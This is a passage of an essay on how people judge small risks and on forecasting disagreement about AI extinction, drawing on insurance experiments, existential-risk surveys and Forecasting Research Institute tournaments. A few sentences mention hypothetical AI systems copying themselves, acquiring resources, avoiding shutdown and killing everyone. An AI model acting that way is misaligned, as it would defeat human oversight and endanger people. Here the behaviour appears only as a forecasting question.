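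Vague odds made these participants more cautious, so someone who rejects precaution because nobody knows the odds is going against a common tendency. The objection may be sincere, but it could also appeal most to people who weren't worried to begin with. The experiment can't settle this, and the link between worry and payment doesn't prove that worrying made people pay.

Economists have had trouble fitting both kinds of response into one theory. Many standard formulas assume that people give low probabilities more weight than they deserve. *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2009) shows that people who followed these formulas would insure fully against any loss that was rare enough, even at an unfair price. Real people don't, so al-Nowaihi and Dhami conclude that a theory also has to allow for people ignoring extremely low probabilities.

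Many people's choices need no special explanation, though. In an online experiment in *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, participants knew the probability of a hurricane and the size of the loss, and could buy insurance in each of several periods. Of these participants, 63% made choices consistent with maximizing expected utility, although they may have reached them in some other way.

### Single trips and lifetimes

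Few American motorists wore seat belts in the 1970s, although most knew that belts worked. In their seat-belt study, Slovic and colleagues suggest that safe trips were part of the reason. Each trip without an accident rewards drivers who don't wear a belt, while those who do have put up with some discomfort for no benefit. Most drivers also consider themselves better than average, and in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (1985), Slovic and colleagues add that even bad drivers make trip after trip without a crash and take this as proof of their skill.

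About 1 trip in 3.5 million ended in a death, and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. An American who makes 800 trips a year for 50 years makes 40,000 trips, so the lifetime chance of a fatal accident is

1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000 ≈ 1%

The same calculation gives a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

Slovic and colleagues showed these figures to 79 people, most of them students. One group read the single-trip figures and a statement that wearing a belt was therefore unnecessary. The other read the lifetime figures and a statement that wearing one was important. In the first group, 10% thought the information would change how often they wore a belt, while 39% of the second group expected to wear one more. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the first group and 78% in the second. After everyone had seen both arguments, 80% found the lifetime argument more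 convincing.

This is weak evidence about the figures themselves, because each group also read advice that pushed its members in the expected direction. Participants reported only what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they did it.

In a better test, Chaudhry and colleagues ran six experiments with real money and told some participants the chance of at least one loss over many years instead of the chance in a single year. A 1% yearly chance of a flood becomes a 26% chance over a 30-year mortgage. People who saw the long-run figure were more likely to protect themselves, and the effect didn't fade as they made repeated decisions and saw the results. Stating the risk over very long periods had a weaker effect than the size of the probability alone would suggest.

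Considering a longer period doesn't change whether a precaution is worth taking, though, because the costs add up too. A flood policy that costs $1,200 a year costs $36,000 over 30 years. If the risk and the price stay the same each year, the policy is worth buying for both periods or for neither. So someone who would buy it after hearing that the risk is 26% over 30 years, but not after hearing that it is 1% a year, isn't comparing the risk with the price in at least one case.

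Forecasts of catastrophe can have the same effect. A 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 works out to about 1 in 1,400 a year. Anyone who would support precautions after hearing only the first number, but not after hearing only the second, is responding to the wording.

Even on a single trip, a belt that halves the chance of being killed is worth about $1.40 at $10 million per life.

### The cost of finding out

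Slovic and colleagues still thought it was partly rational not to wear a seat belt. People have limited time and attention, and they couldn't lead productive lives if they worried about every falling elevator, exploding television and bursting dam.

Kunreuther and Pauly (2001) model this idea in *Ignoring Disaster*. A household knows how much it would lose in a flood, but not how likely a flood is or what insurance costs. Finding out takes time and effort. The household can ignore insurance, look for information and then decide, or buy immediately from the first insurer it contacts.

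Suppose the household thinks there is a 1-in-10 chance that its home is in serious danger of flooding, and otherwise no danger. If the home is in danger, insurance would be worth $500 more to the household than it costs. Finding out whether the home is in danger is then worth $50 on average. If the research would take an evening that the household values at $100, it should do nothing, even though it accepts that a flood could happen. If it thought the chance of serious danger was 1 in 4, finding out would be worth $125, and it should do the research.

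On this account, people ignore risks below a threshold set by the cost of information, and the threshold should fall as that cost falls. The explanation doesn't depend on philosophical arguments for treating a tiny probability as zero. *Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) says that insurers and regulators can help offset the threshold's effect. They could, for example, add flood and earthquake coverage to ordinary home insurance, so that people don't have to investigate each danger separately.

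People can also estimate the danger from the price of insurance. If competing insurers charge $300 a year for $100,000 of cover, they must expect to pay out on fewer than 3 policies in 1,000. Someone who trusts the market could therefore buy without researching the risk. Kunreuther and Pauly admit that people often don't. They suggest that many expect to be overcharged, and that a persistent agent adds to this suspicion because customers assume their premiums pay for the agent's effort.

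Other evidence fits the model less well. In one experiment that Kunreuther and Pauly cite, only 22% of participants asked for probabilities before making risky business decisions. In another, people judged a chemical plant about equally safe whether its chance of causing a death was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. The model assumes that people have at least a rough idea of which risks are too small to investigate, but someone who can't tell these probabilities apart may ignore the wrong risks.

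Most voters who have never looked into AI risk have a good excuse, since learning about it takes time and effort and one person's vote is very unlikely to change the policy. A government deciding whether to spend $400 billion on preventing catastrophes has a much weaker excuse, because a $10 million study of the risks would cost one forty-thousandth as much as the programme.

### Excessive precaution

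Paying too little attention to probability can also make people too cautious. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) call this probability neglect, in which people focus on how terrible an outcome would be and hardly consider how likely it is.

In one experiment, people said what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1%, and only $10 when it was 99%. When the threat was a $20 penalty instead, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance as a 1% chance.

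Sunstein and Zeckhauser then asked law students what they would pay to remove a risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. They varied the size of the risk, and told some students that the cancer would be gruesome and intensely painful. Dividing the median payment by the risk gives the amount that it implies for preventing one case of cancer:

| Risk removed | Description | Median payment | Implied value per case |
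|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Plain | $100 | $10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | Gruesome | $100 | $10 million |
| 1 in a million | Plain | $25 | $25 million |
| 1 in a million | Gruesome | $200 | $200 million |

With the gruesome description, students would pay twice as much to remove a tenth of the risk. That difference could easily be due to chance, because some groups had as few as 13 people. But even with the plain description, payments rose only fourfold when the risk rose tenfold.

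Anger can have a similar effect. Another experiment compared radiation from nuclear waste, which other people create, with radon, a natural gas that collects in basements. Outrage about the waste affected people's responses almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did.

People also seem to overvalue complete safety. Kunreuther and Pauly describe a survey about an insect spray that poisoned 30 people for every 10,000 bottles sold. Respondents would pay about $2 more for a spray with half the risk, but $8 more for one with no risk. They therefore valued the second half of the reduction three times as much as the first, although each half would prevent the same number of poisonings.

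These overreactions can kill people. While snipers were shooting people around Washington in 2002, some residents drove long distances to buy gas in Virginia. Sunstein and Zeckhauser think precautions like this almost certainly increased the overall risk of death, because driving is dangerous too.

Psychology can therefore mislead supporters of precaution as well as their opponents. A vivid story about AI killing everyone could persuade people to support a halt whether the chance is 10% or 1 in 10 million. For the same reason, a proposal that promises to eliminate the danger may attract more support than one that would remove most of it for far less money.

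### How bad people think extinction would be

Insurance protects people against losses they can recover from or at least imagine. Extinction is different, and people might neglect it because they don't think it would be much worse than other disasters.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found in surveys that only 23% of people judge extinction uniquely bad. They first asked 183 Americans about extinction in general. Of these, 78% called it bad, and most felt strongly that humanity should prevent it. On average, respondents also thought that funding efforts to reduce the risk was somewhat more important than funding areas such as education and health care. Indifference to extinction is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of action.

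The researchers then asked British and American adults to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. They counted someone as finding extinction uniquely bad if that person thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from nobody to 80%. Other groups saw a different version of the question:

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
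| Standard question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the victims and neglect the distant future. The zebra and infertility scenarios draw attention away from immediate deaths, and the reminder draws it towards later generations. The American result for infertility might be due to chance.

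The usual answer isn't necessarily a mistake. With 8 billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills the remaining 1.6 billion, so anyone who counts only deaths should think the first is worse. But if a short reminder is enough to change many people's answers, some of those who ignored future generations probably hadn't considered them, rather than decided they don't matter.

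This affects the longtermist argument for precaution much more than Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case, which doesn't rely on later generations.

### Spending on the wrong threats

People who agree to spend money on existential risks can still spend it badly. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (2025), Elga, Zhu and Griffiths asked participants to imagine running an organization that tries to prevent human extinction and dividing $100 million among three independent threats. For each threat, participants saw the chance of disaster and how much spending the whole budget on that threat would reduce it.

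Humanity has to survive every threat, so the chances of survival multiply. Suppose there are only two threats, and we have a 20% chance of surviving one and a 60% chance of surviving the other. Spending the whole budget on either would raise its survival chance by 20 percentage points:

| How the money is spent | Survive the deadlier threat | Survive the milder threat | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
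| Not at all | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| All on the milder threat | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Half on each | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| All on the deadlier threat | 40% | 60% | 24% |

The budget adds the same 20 points to either threat's survival chance, but those points do more good when the chance is low. To find the best split, Elga and colleagues divide each threat's survival chance by the number of points the whole budget would add to it, and call the result "complacency". The money should go first to the threat with the lowest complacency until it matches the next lowest, and then to both. In the example, complacency starts at 1 for the deadlier threat and 3 for the other. Spending the whole budget on the deadlier threat raises its complacency only to 2, so that threat should get everything.

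In the first experiment, 783 participants solved problems like this and divided the money too evenly. They correctly gave more to threats that money would reduce a lot, but not nearly enough to those that humanity was least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to these choices and to the ideal ones. Participants gave the effect of money about 80% of its ideal weight, but the chance of survival only about 27%.

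Another 1,289 people saw the same problems with the numbers expressed as chances of survival instead of disaster. Some also saw how many times larger each survival chance would become if the whole budget went to that threat. Neither change improved their choices. Elga and colleagues therefore recommend showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each with its effect on overall survival, instead of asking them to compare threats one at a time.

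This mistake would matter less in reality than it did in the experiment, where some threats had a survival chance as low as 1%. On Toby Ord's estimates, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving AI this century and a 97% chance of surviving engineered pandemics. Cutting the AI risk by 1 percentage point would raise the chance of surviving both by 0.97 points, and cutting the pandemic risk by 1 point would raise it by 0.90. That difference is small, so how much a given sum would reduce each risk matters far more. The participants also had to divide a budget, so we can't tell from their choices whether they would have spent the money at all.

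### A game that ends when you lose

*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes a game in which people decide how much to spend on reducing risk. Participants played 100 rounds for a cash bonus. Each round carried a 2.5%, 5% or 10% risk of "extinction", which meant losing the whole bonus and any chance to earn more. Every £0.02 a player spent halved the risk for that round.

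Small risks add up quickly in such a game. Someone who faced a 2.5% risk in every round and spent nothing would have an 8% chance of surviving all 100 rounds. Spending £0.02 per round would raise that to 28%.

The first £0.02 is worth spending if half the risk, multiplied by everything the player stands to lose, is more than £0.02. The player stands to lose the bonus so far and any further earnings they expect. At a 2.5% risk, that total must be above £1.60 to justify spending, and at 10% it must be above £0.40. A second £0.02 removes half as much risk as the first, so the total must be twice as large to justify it.

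Players spent too much on small risks and too little on larger ones. They also failed to adjust their spending properly as the game went on, so they went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. Their mistake was similar to that of Elga's participants, who also responded too weakly to differences in risk. This doesn't support the idea that people ignore small risks, although even the smallest risk in the game was larger than the rarest risks in the insurance experiments.

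The same mistake could lead a government to overspend on a minor threat while neglecting a serious one. Its policy as a whole could not then be called simply too cautious or too complacent. But the players were deciding about small sums of their own money, and no lives were at stake.

### Who controls the end of the world

Some people's beliefs about how the world will end affect what they want to do about it. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports a survey, led by the psychologist Matthew Billet, of 1,409 religiously diverse Americans. About a third agreed that the world would end in their lifetime.

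Billet and colleagues measured five parts of people's beliefs about the end of the world: how soon it will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. They then asked about economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological threats.

People who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it saw more danger and supported more extreme action. People who felt some personal control over the outcome were also more willing to accept dramatic steps by governments. People who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support prevention.

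These results count against the idea that people who expect the world to end soon stop caring about the future. But they are correlations, so another difference between the groups, such as politics, might explain some of them.

A person who believes that God will decide when the world ends isn't necessarily neglecting probability. They may think the risk is high but that no precaution would reduce it, so rejecting one passes the dam test. Someone trying to change their mind has to argue that human action can make a difference, because repeating that the danger is real won't help.

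### Causes and mistakes

An official can refuse a precaution for a bad reason and still be right. Suppose an official rejects the $40 million dam repair only because the dam has never failed. The decision is still correct, because the repair costs more than it is worth if each life saved is valued at $5 million. Likewise, an official who approves the $10 million repair in a panic after watching a disaster film has still made the right decision. To show that either decision is mistaken, a critic has to find an error about the probability, the loss, the cost or how much the repair would achieve.

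The cause of a refusal matters more when others treat the refusal as evidence. If an experienced engineer isn't worried about a dam, that is normally some reason to think the dam is safe. But if the engineer would have been just as calm about a dam that was 100 times as likely to fail, the lack of worry is no evidence that this one is safe. Likewise, an engineer's alarm is no evidence of danger if a much safer dam would have caused the same alarm.

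One way to test whether a stated reason is the real one is to change the fact it depends on. Someone who says that a 1% risk is too small to act on should be able to name a probability that would be large enough. Someone who objects to the price should be interested in a cheaper version. If no such change would alter their answer, it probably rests on something else, possibly a better reason that they haven't mentioned.

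The experiments can't replace this kind of questioning. Most participants were students or members of the public who spent a short time on an unfamiliar problem. Their results show what people tend to do, but not why a particular expert opposes a particular law. Whether or not Narayanan and Kapoor were too relaxed about AI when they criticized extinction forecasts in 2024, the forecasters still have no reference class.

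## What forecasting studies show about the disagreement

Forecasters have no comparable past cases against which to check an estimate of extinction risk, but they can debate the estimate with people who disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two long projects in which participants did this, and it has begun to compare their short-range forecasts with what happened.

### The 2022 tournament

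From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They first made private forecasts, then worked in teams that debated the questions and wrote up the main arguments on each side. In these forecasts, a catastrophe means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left. Rose Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the institute, gives these medians.

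| AI risk | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters' figure, but estimates varied far more within each group. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, and at least a tenth of the superforecasters put the chance at 1 in 5 million or less. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' estimates ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, seven of 163 forecasters put the chance at exactly zero. If they meant it literally, nothing their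 teammates said could have changed their estimates, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

It is hard to reward forecasters for accuracy about 2100 because few of them will be alive then. The institute set money aside for short-range questions, to be paid out in 2024 and 2030. For later dates, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards the forecasters who come closest to predicting what the superforecasters and the experts will say. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the reasoning in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In a separate test with 1,500 members of the public, people paid for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for being right, and both groups were more accurate than people who were not paid. But that test used short-range questions,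 and the tournament's main long-range figures are the forecasters' own beliefs, for which they were not paid.

Forecasters who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of extinction. Among the top fifth, the median estimate was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though only five AI experts were included. Superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting answers mainly because they were better at predicting one another's. They are a small community that often discusses forecasts, so their success may show only that they know each other well.

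Neither group was a random sample. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, which would have left a group more worried than superforecasters in general. The most worried experts may not have had time for a four-month forecasting exercise.

The two groups disagreed much less about what to fund. When Hadshar and the institute looked at how participants would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among efforts to prevent existential catastrophes, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of each. The one exception was a question about dividing $50 billion in a world with no such spending, where superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second in the survey after the tournament. So a person can put the probability of extinction from AI at well under 1% and still think that preventing it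 should get the next dollar of funding. These questions assumed that the money was already available, though, and didn't require anyone to give up a technology.

### Why few minds changed

Between the first private forecasts and the end of the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points fell by about half, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger doubts that this counts as much convergence, and adds that growing attention to AI safety in the news at the time might explain the experts' drop just as well as persuasion does.

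Karger, who read the debates as they happened, saw some of them stall over whom to trust. An expert would cite the estimates in Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster would answer that this was one philosopher's opinion. People sometimes changed a forecast when a teammate pointed out a fact they had missed. But there were few such facts to find about extinction, and nobody could look up whether an AI would kill everyone. Skeptics argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to use the resources needed to kill them. Others answered that an AI might use engineered diseases or weapons not yet invented, and would only have to succeed once.

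Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and done so more freely because no result would embarrass them. This would help explain why four months of discussion moved neither side much, which they argue would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated other people's long-term forecasts.

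The first of these findings is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who sincerely thinks the danger is decades away would forecast the same way. Misjudging other people's views is harder to explain without bias. But superforecasters who expect little to happen by 2100 and experts who expect disaster are equally safe from embarrassment, so this explanation is no reason to believe one side over the other.

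People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. Some people may be pessimistic by temperament, or the risks may be connected, for instance because they all depend on how well governments handle a crisis. Either way, an argument about AI alone is unlikely to persuade someone whose estimate comes from a general view of how fragile the world is.

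### Percentages and odds

The institute also asked several hundred members of the public the same questions. Their median estimates were a 2% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. After seeing the odds of some rare events, they answered again in the form "1 in X", and their median fell to 1 in 30 million for AI, as titotal describes, and to 1 in 15 million for all causes.

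For cost-benefit analysis, that change matters far more than the quarrel between experts and superforecasters. Take a programme that removes a tenth of the risk that AI causes extinction by 2100. Counting only 330 million Americans, at $10 million per life and with no discount for delay, it would be worth this much:

| Whose estimate | Risk by 2100 | Expected deaths prevented | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
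| AI experts | 3% | 990,000 | $9.9 trillion |
| Public, as a percentage | 2% | 660,000 | $6.6 trillion |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 125,000 | $1.25 trillion |
| Public, as odds | 1 in 30 million | 1 | $11 million |

A programme that costs $400 billion passes by a wide margin with the first three estimates and fails by a wide margin with the last. The choice between experts and superforecasters would change the result only if the programme cost between $1.25 trillion and $9.9 trillion. Karger recommends trying both groups' forecasts. If they lead to the same decision, there is no need to settle which group to trust.

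The 2% may have been only a way of saying "unlikely", but the second answer may not be a literal estimate either. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the rarest events from the list of examples, and several people chose the lowest number left. They may have been saying that extinction is about as unlikely as anything on the list, whatever the list contained, and not that its probability is 1 in 30 million.

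Examples of known risks can still help people estimate small probabilities. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, which is closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one case, and researchers can look up deaths from stings, which they can't do for a future catastrophe.

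Well-informed people can also choose numbers that don't match their words. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI, then put the chance at around 15%. When he spoke to Rodriguez, nobody had repeated the test with superforecasters or AI experts, so we don't know whether their answers would drop as the public's did. Until someone repeats it, a critic can reasonably say that a 3% median might partly reflect the format of the question, but can't justify replacing it with one in 30 million.

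### Eight weeks looking for the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more structure. Its 2024 paper, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI, recruited through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The question was about existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

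The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussions didn't account for all of this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. These three had come to expect more precaution, which doesn't mean they thought AI would be less dangerous without it.

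Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. It is also not unusual for adversarial collaborations to end without anyone changing their mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said no one's had, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

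The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that will mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator, such as the organization now called METR, would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that, for the median pair of participants, the answer would shrink the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

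That is a small change, and part of the reason is arithmetic. Someone's estimate today should equal the average of what they expect to believe later, weighted by how likely each answer is. The institute gives the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and the other would raise it to 29.7%:

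0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A reassuring answer would greatly lower this person's estimate, but it probably won't come, because if it were likely, the estimate would already be lower. For the skeptics, the unlikely answer was the alarming one. They gave about a 1% chance that evaluators would find such abilities in AI by 2030, and said that if this happened, they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. This tenfold increase would close less than one percentage point of the gap.

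A long war between major powers was another crux for the concerned group, perhaps because it could set off a rush to build more powerful AI. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. The institute thinks this is mainly because they trust their peers to change their minds only for a good reason. It could also be conformity, in which case a whole group might stay wrong.

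The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. The skeptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, but also the loss of half the population or a severe fall in human well-being.

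If a 30% risk were spread evenly over a thousand years, about 2.7 percentage points of it would fall before 2100, which is more than 20 times the skeptics' 0.12%. So the skeptics must expect most of the danger to come after 2100, or to cause harm short of permanent collapse, or both.

The remaining disagreement came mostly from different starting points. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Each side had chosen a different set of past cases, which is the reference-class problem again, and neither found a reason to switch in eight weeks of discussion.

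Many skeptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high, though these were far below the concerned group's. One wrote that policy should be the same for a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as for a 25% chance, since both are "too damn high". By the dam test, that can't be quite right, because the higher estimate justifies spending 25 times as much if a precaution removes the same fraction of the risk in both cases. But the comment is a reason not to assume that everyone with a low estimate opposes precaution.

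### Who expected AI to improve this fast

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports how much probability each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
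| Its score on MMLU, a broad exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and superforecasters were further off. But the experts' advantage didn't extend to the other subjects. Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Forecasters expected green technology to improve much faster than it did, and the experts made the larger errors. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters predicted $4.50, and it cost $7.50. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because they expect technology in general to move quickly.

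Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The questions favored these rules because many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Both rules would also correctly predict no extinction every year until the year it occurred.

A later comparison of AI forecasts with 18 months of progress had similar results. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher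 expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Todd is hardly neutral, since he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he does include his own mistakes. He expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by December 2027. These misses are less independent than they look, because AI improved quickly at many things at once, and a forecaster who misjudged that one trend would get most of the questions wrong.

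Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate, while others were too low or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual score of 40.7%. The same respondents were 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

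How much should the misses change anyone's view of extinction? The tournament offers a rough answer, because the institute asked participants afterwards how their estimates would change if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. This meant AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labor entirely, or to transform the economy as much as that would. Among those who replied, the medians were:

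| Chance that AI causes extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if general AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if general AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The superforecasters' low figure depended partly on their expectation of slow AI progress. Someone who adopted it because of their track record now has a reason to trust it less and to move some way towards 1%, their own estimate for a world where AI arrives sooner. At 1%, the risk would be more than four times as high, so a precaution that removes a given share of it would be worth more than four times as much.

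Even when both groups assume the same faster progress, the experts still put the risk by 2100 six times higher than the superforecasters do. This remaining disagreement is about whether a very capable AI would want to kill everyone, whether it could, and whether people would stop it, and an AI's score on a mathematics test is almost no evidence on any of these questions.

The forecasters who did best on the 38 short-range questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction risk than those who did worst. Short-range accuracy has therefore not yet helped to show whose long-range estimates to believe, although the institute had hoped it would.

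## Whether to wait for better evidence

Forecasters disagree about how dangerous AI is, and people who oppose precaution often say we should wait until we know more. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. Whether waiting makes sense depends on when the evidence would arrive and which mistakes people could still correct afterwards.

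### When the precaution can't be undone

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked how a society should decide whether to develop a wild area it could never restore, assuming it would later learn more about the area's worth. They found that even a society that doesn't mind risk should be more reluctant to develop the land now than an ordinary comparison of expected values suggests, because leaving it alone keeps both choices open. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines its title term as the expected gain from waiting for information before making an irreversible choice.

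The same reasoning can favor delaying a precaution. Suppose there is a 1-in-5 chance that the dam stands on weak rock. If it does, the weakness adds a 1-in-2,500 chance of failure in each of the 20 years the dam will stay in use, an expected loss of $20 million a year. A concrete buttress would remove this danger for $60 million, which the town can't get back once the concrete sets. In a year, a survey will show whether the rock is weak.

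Build now: 1/5 × $400 million − $60 million = $20 million

Wait, and build only if the rock is weak: 1/5 × ($380 million − $60 million) = $64 million

Building the buttress now passes the dam test, but waiting is better by an expected $44 million. Waiting adds $4 million in expected losses but has a four-in-five chance of saving the town from buying a useless $60 million buttress.

The official should wait even for an imperfect survey if it would detect a third of the cases of weak rock, but not if it would detect only a quarter. If no study could ever settle the question, waiting would gain nothing.

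### When the damage can't be undone

Now suppose that no buttress would help, and the town has to decide whether to raise the water level. Higher water would produce an extra $10 million of electricity a year for 20 years. If the rock is weak, it would also bring the same expected loss of $20 million a year. The survey is still due in a year. These are the expected gains compared with never raising the water:

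| | Raise the water now | Keep it low until the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the water again removes the danger | $158 million | $152 million |
| High water weakens the rock permanently | $120 million | $152 million |

With the same odds and the same survey, the town's best choice depends on whether it can undo the damage. If it can, it should raise the water, collect a year's electricity and lower the water again if the survey finds weak rock. If the damage is permanent, it should wait for the survey before raising the water, because one year of high water could commit it to $400 million of expected losses.

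Waiting to raise the water is therefore a precaution, while waiting to build the buttress delays one. People who want better evidence about AI usually want governments to wait before restricting it, but companies keep building more capable systems in the meantime, which is closer to raising the water.

Many decisions involve both kinds of irreversibility. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where nobody can recover the money spent on cutting emissions or easily reverse the warming. With AI, a government could lift a pause that proved unnecessary, though Bostrom worries that a pause might never end. A system that has escaped human control could be much harder to recall, and extinction is permanent.

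### Why uncertainty alone doesn't favor precaution

The case for early restraint is weaker when people are deciding how much of something to use, rather than whether to use it. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) model a product whose harm builds up, as carbon dioxide does in the air. They compare two societies that face the same risk and ask which should consume less today. One expects research to reveal more about the harm before it decides how much to consume in the second period, and the other expects to learn nothing.

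Research has two opposite effects. People who expect to make better-informed choices later can expect to be better off, so they have less reason to sacrifice now. But they will also consume much more after good news than after bad, which makes their future less predictable and gives cautious people a reason to hold back. The prospect of research reduces today's consumption only if

−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′)

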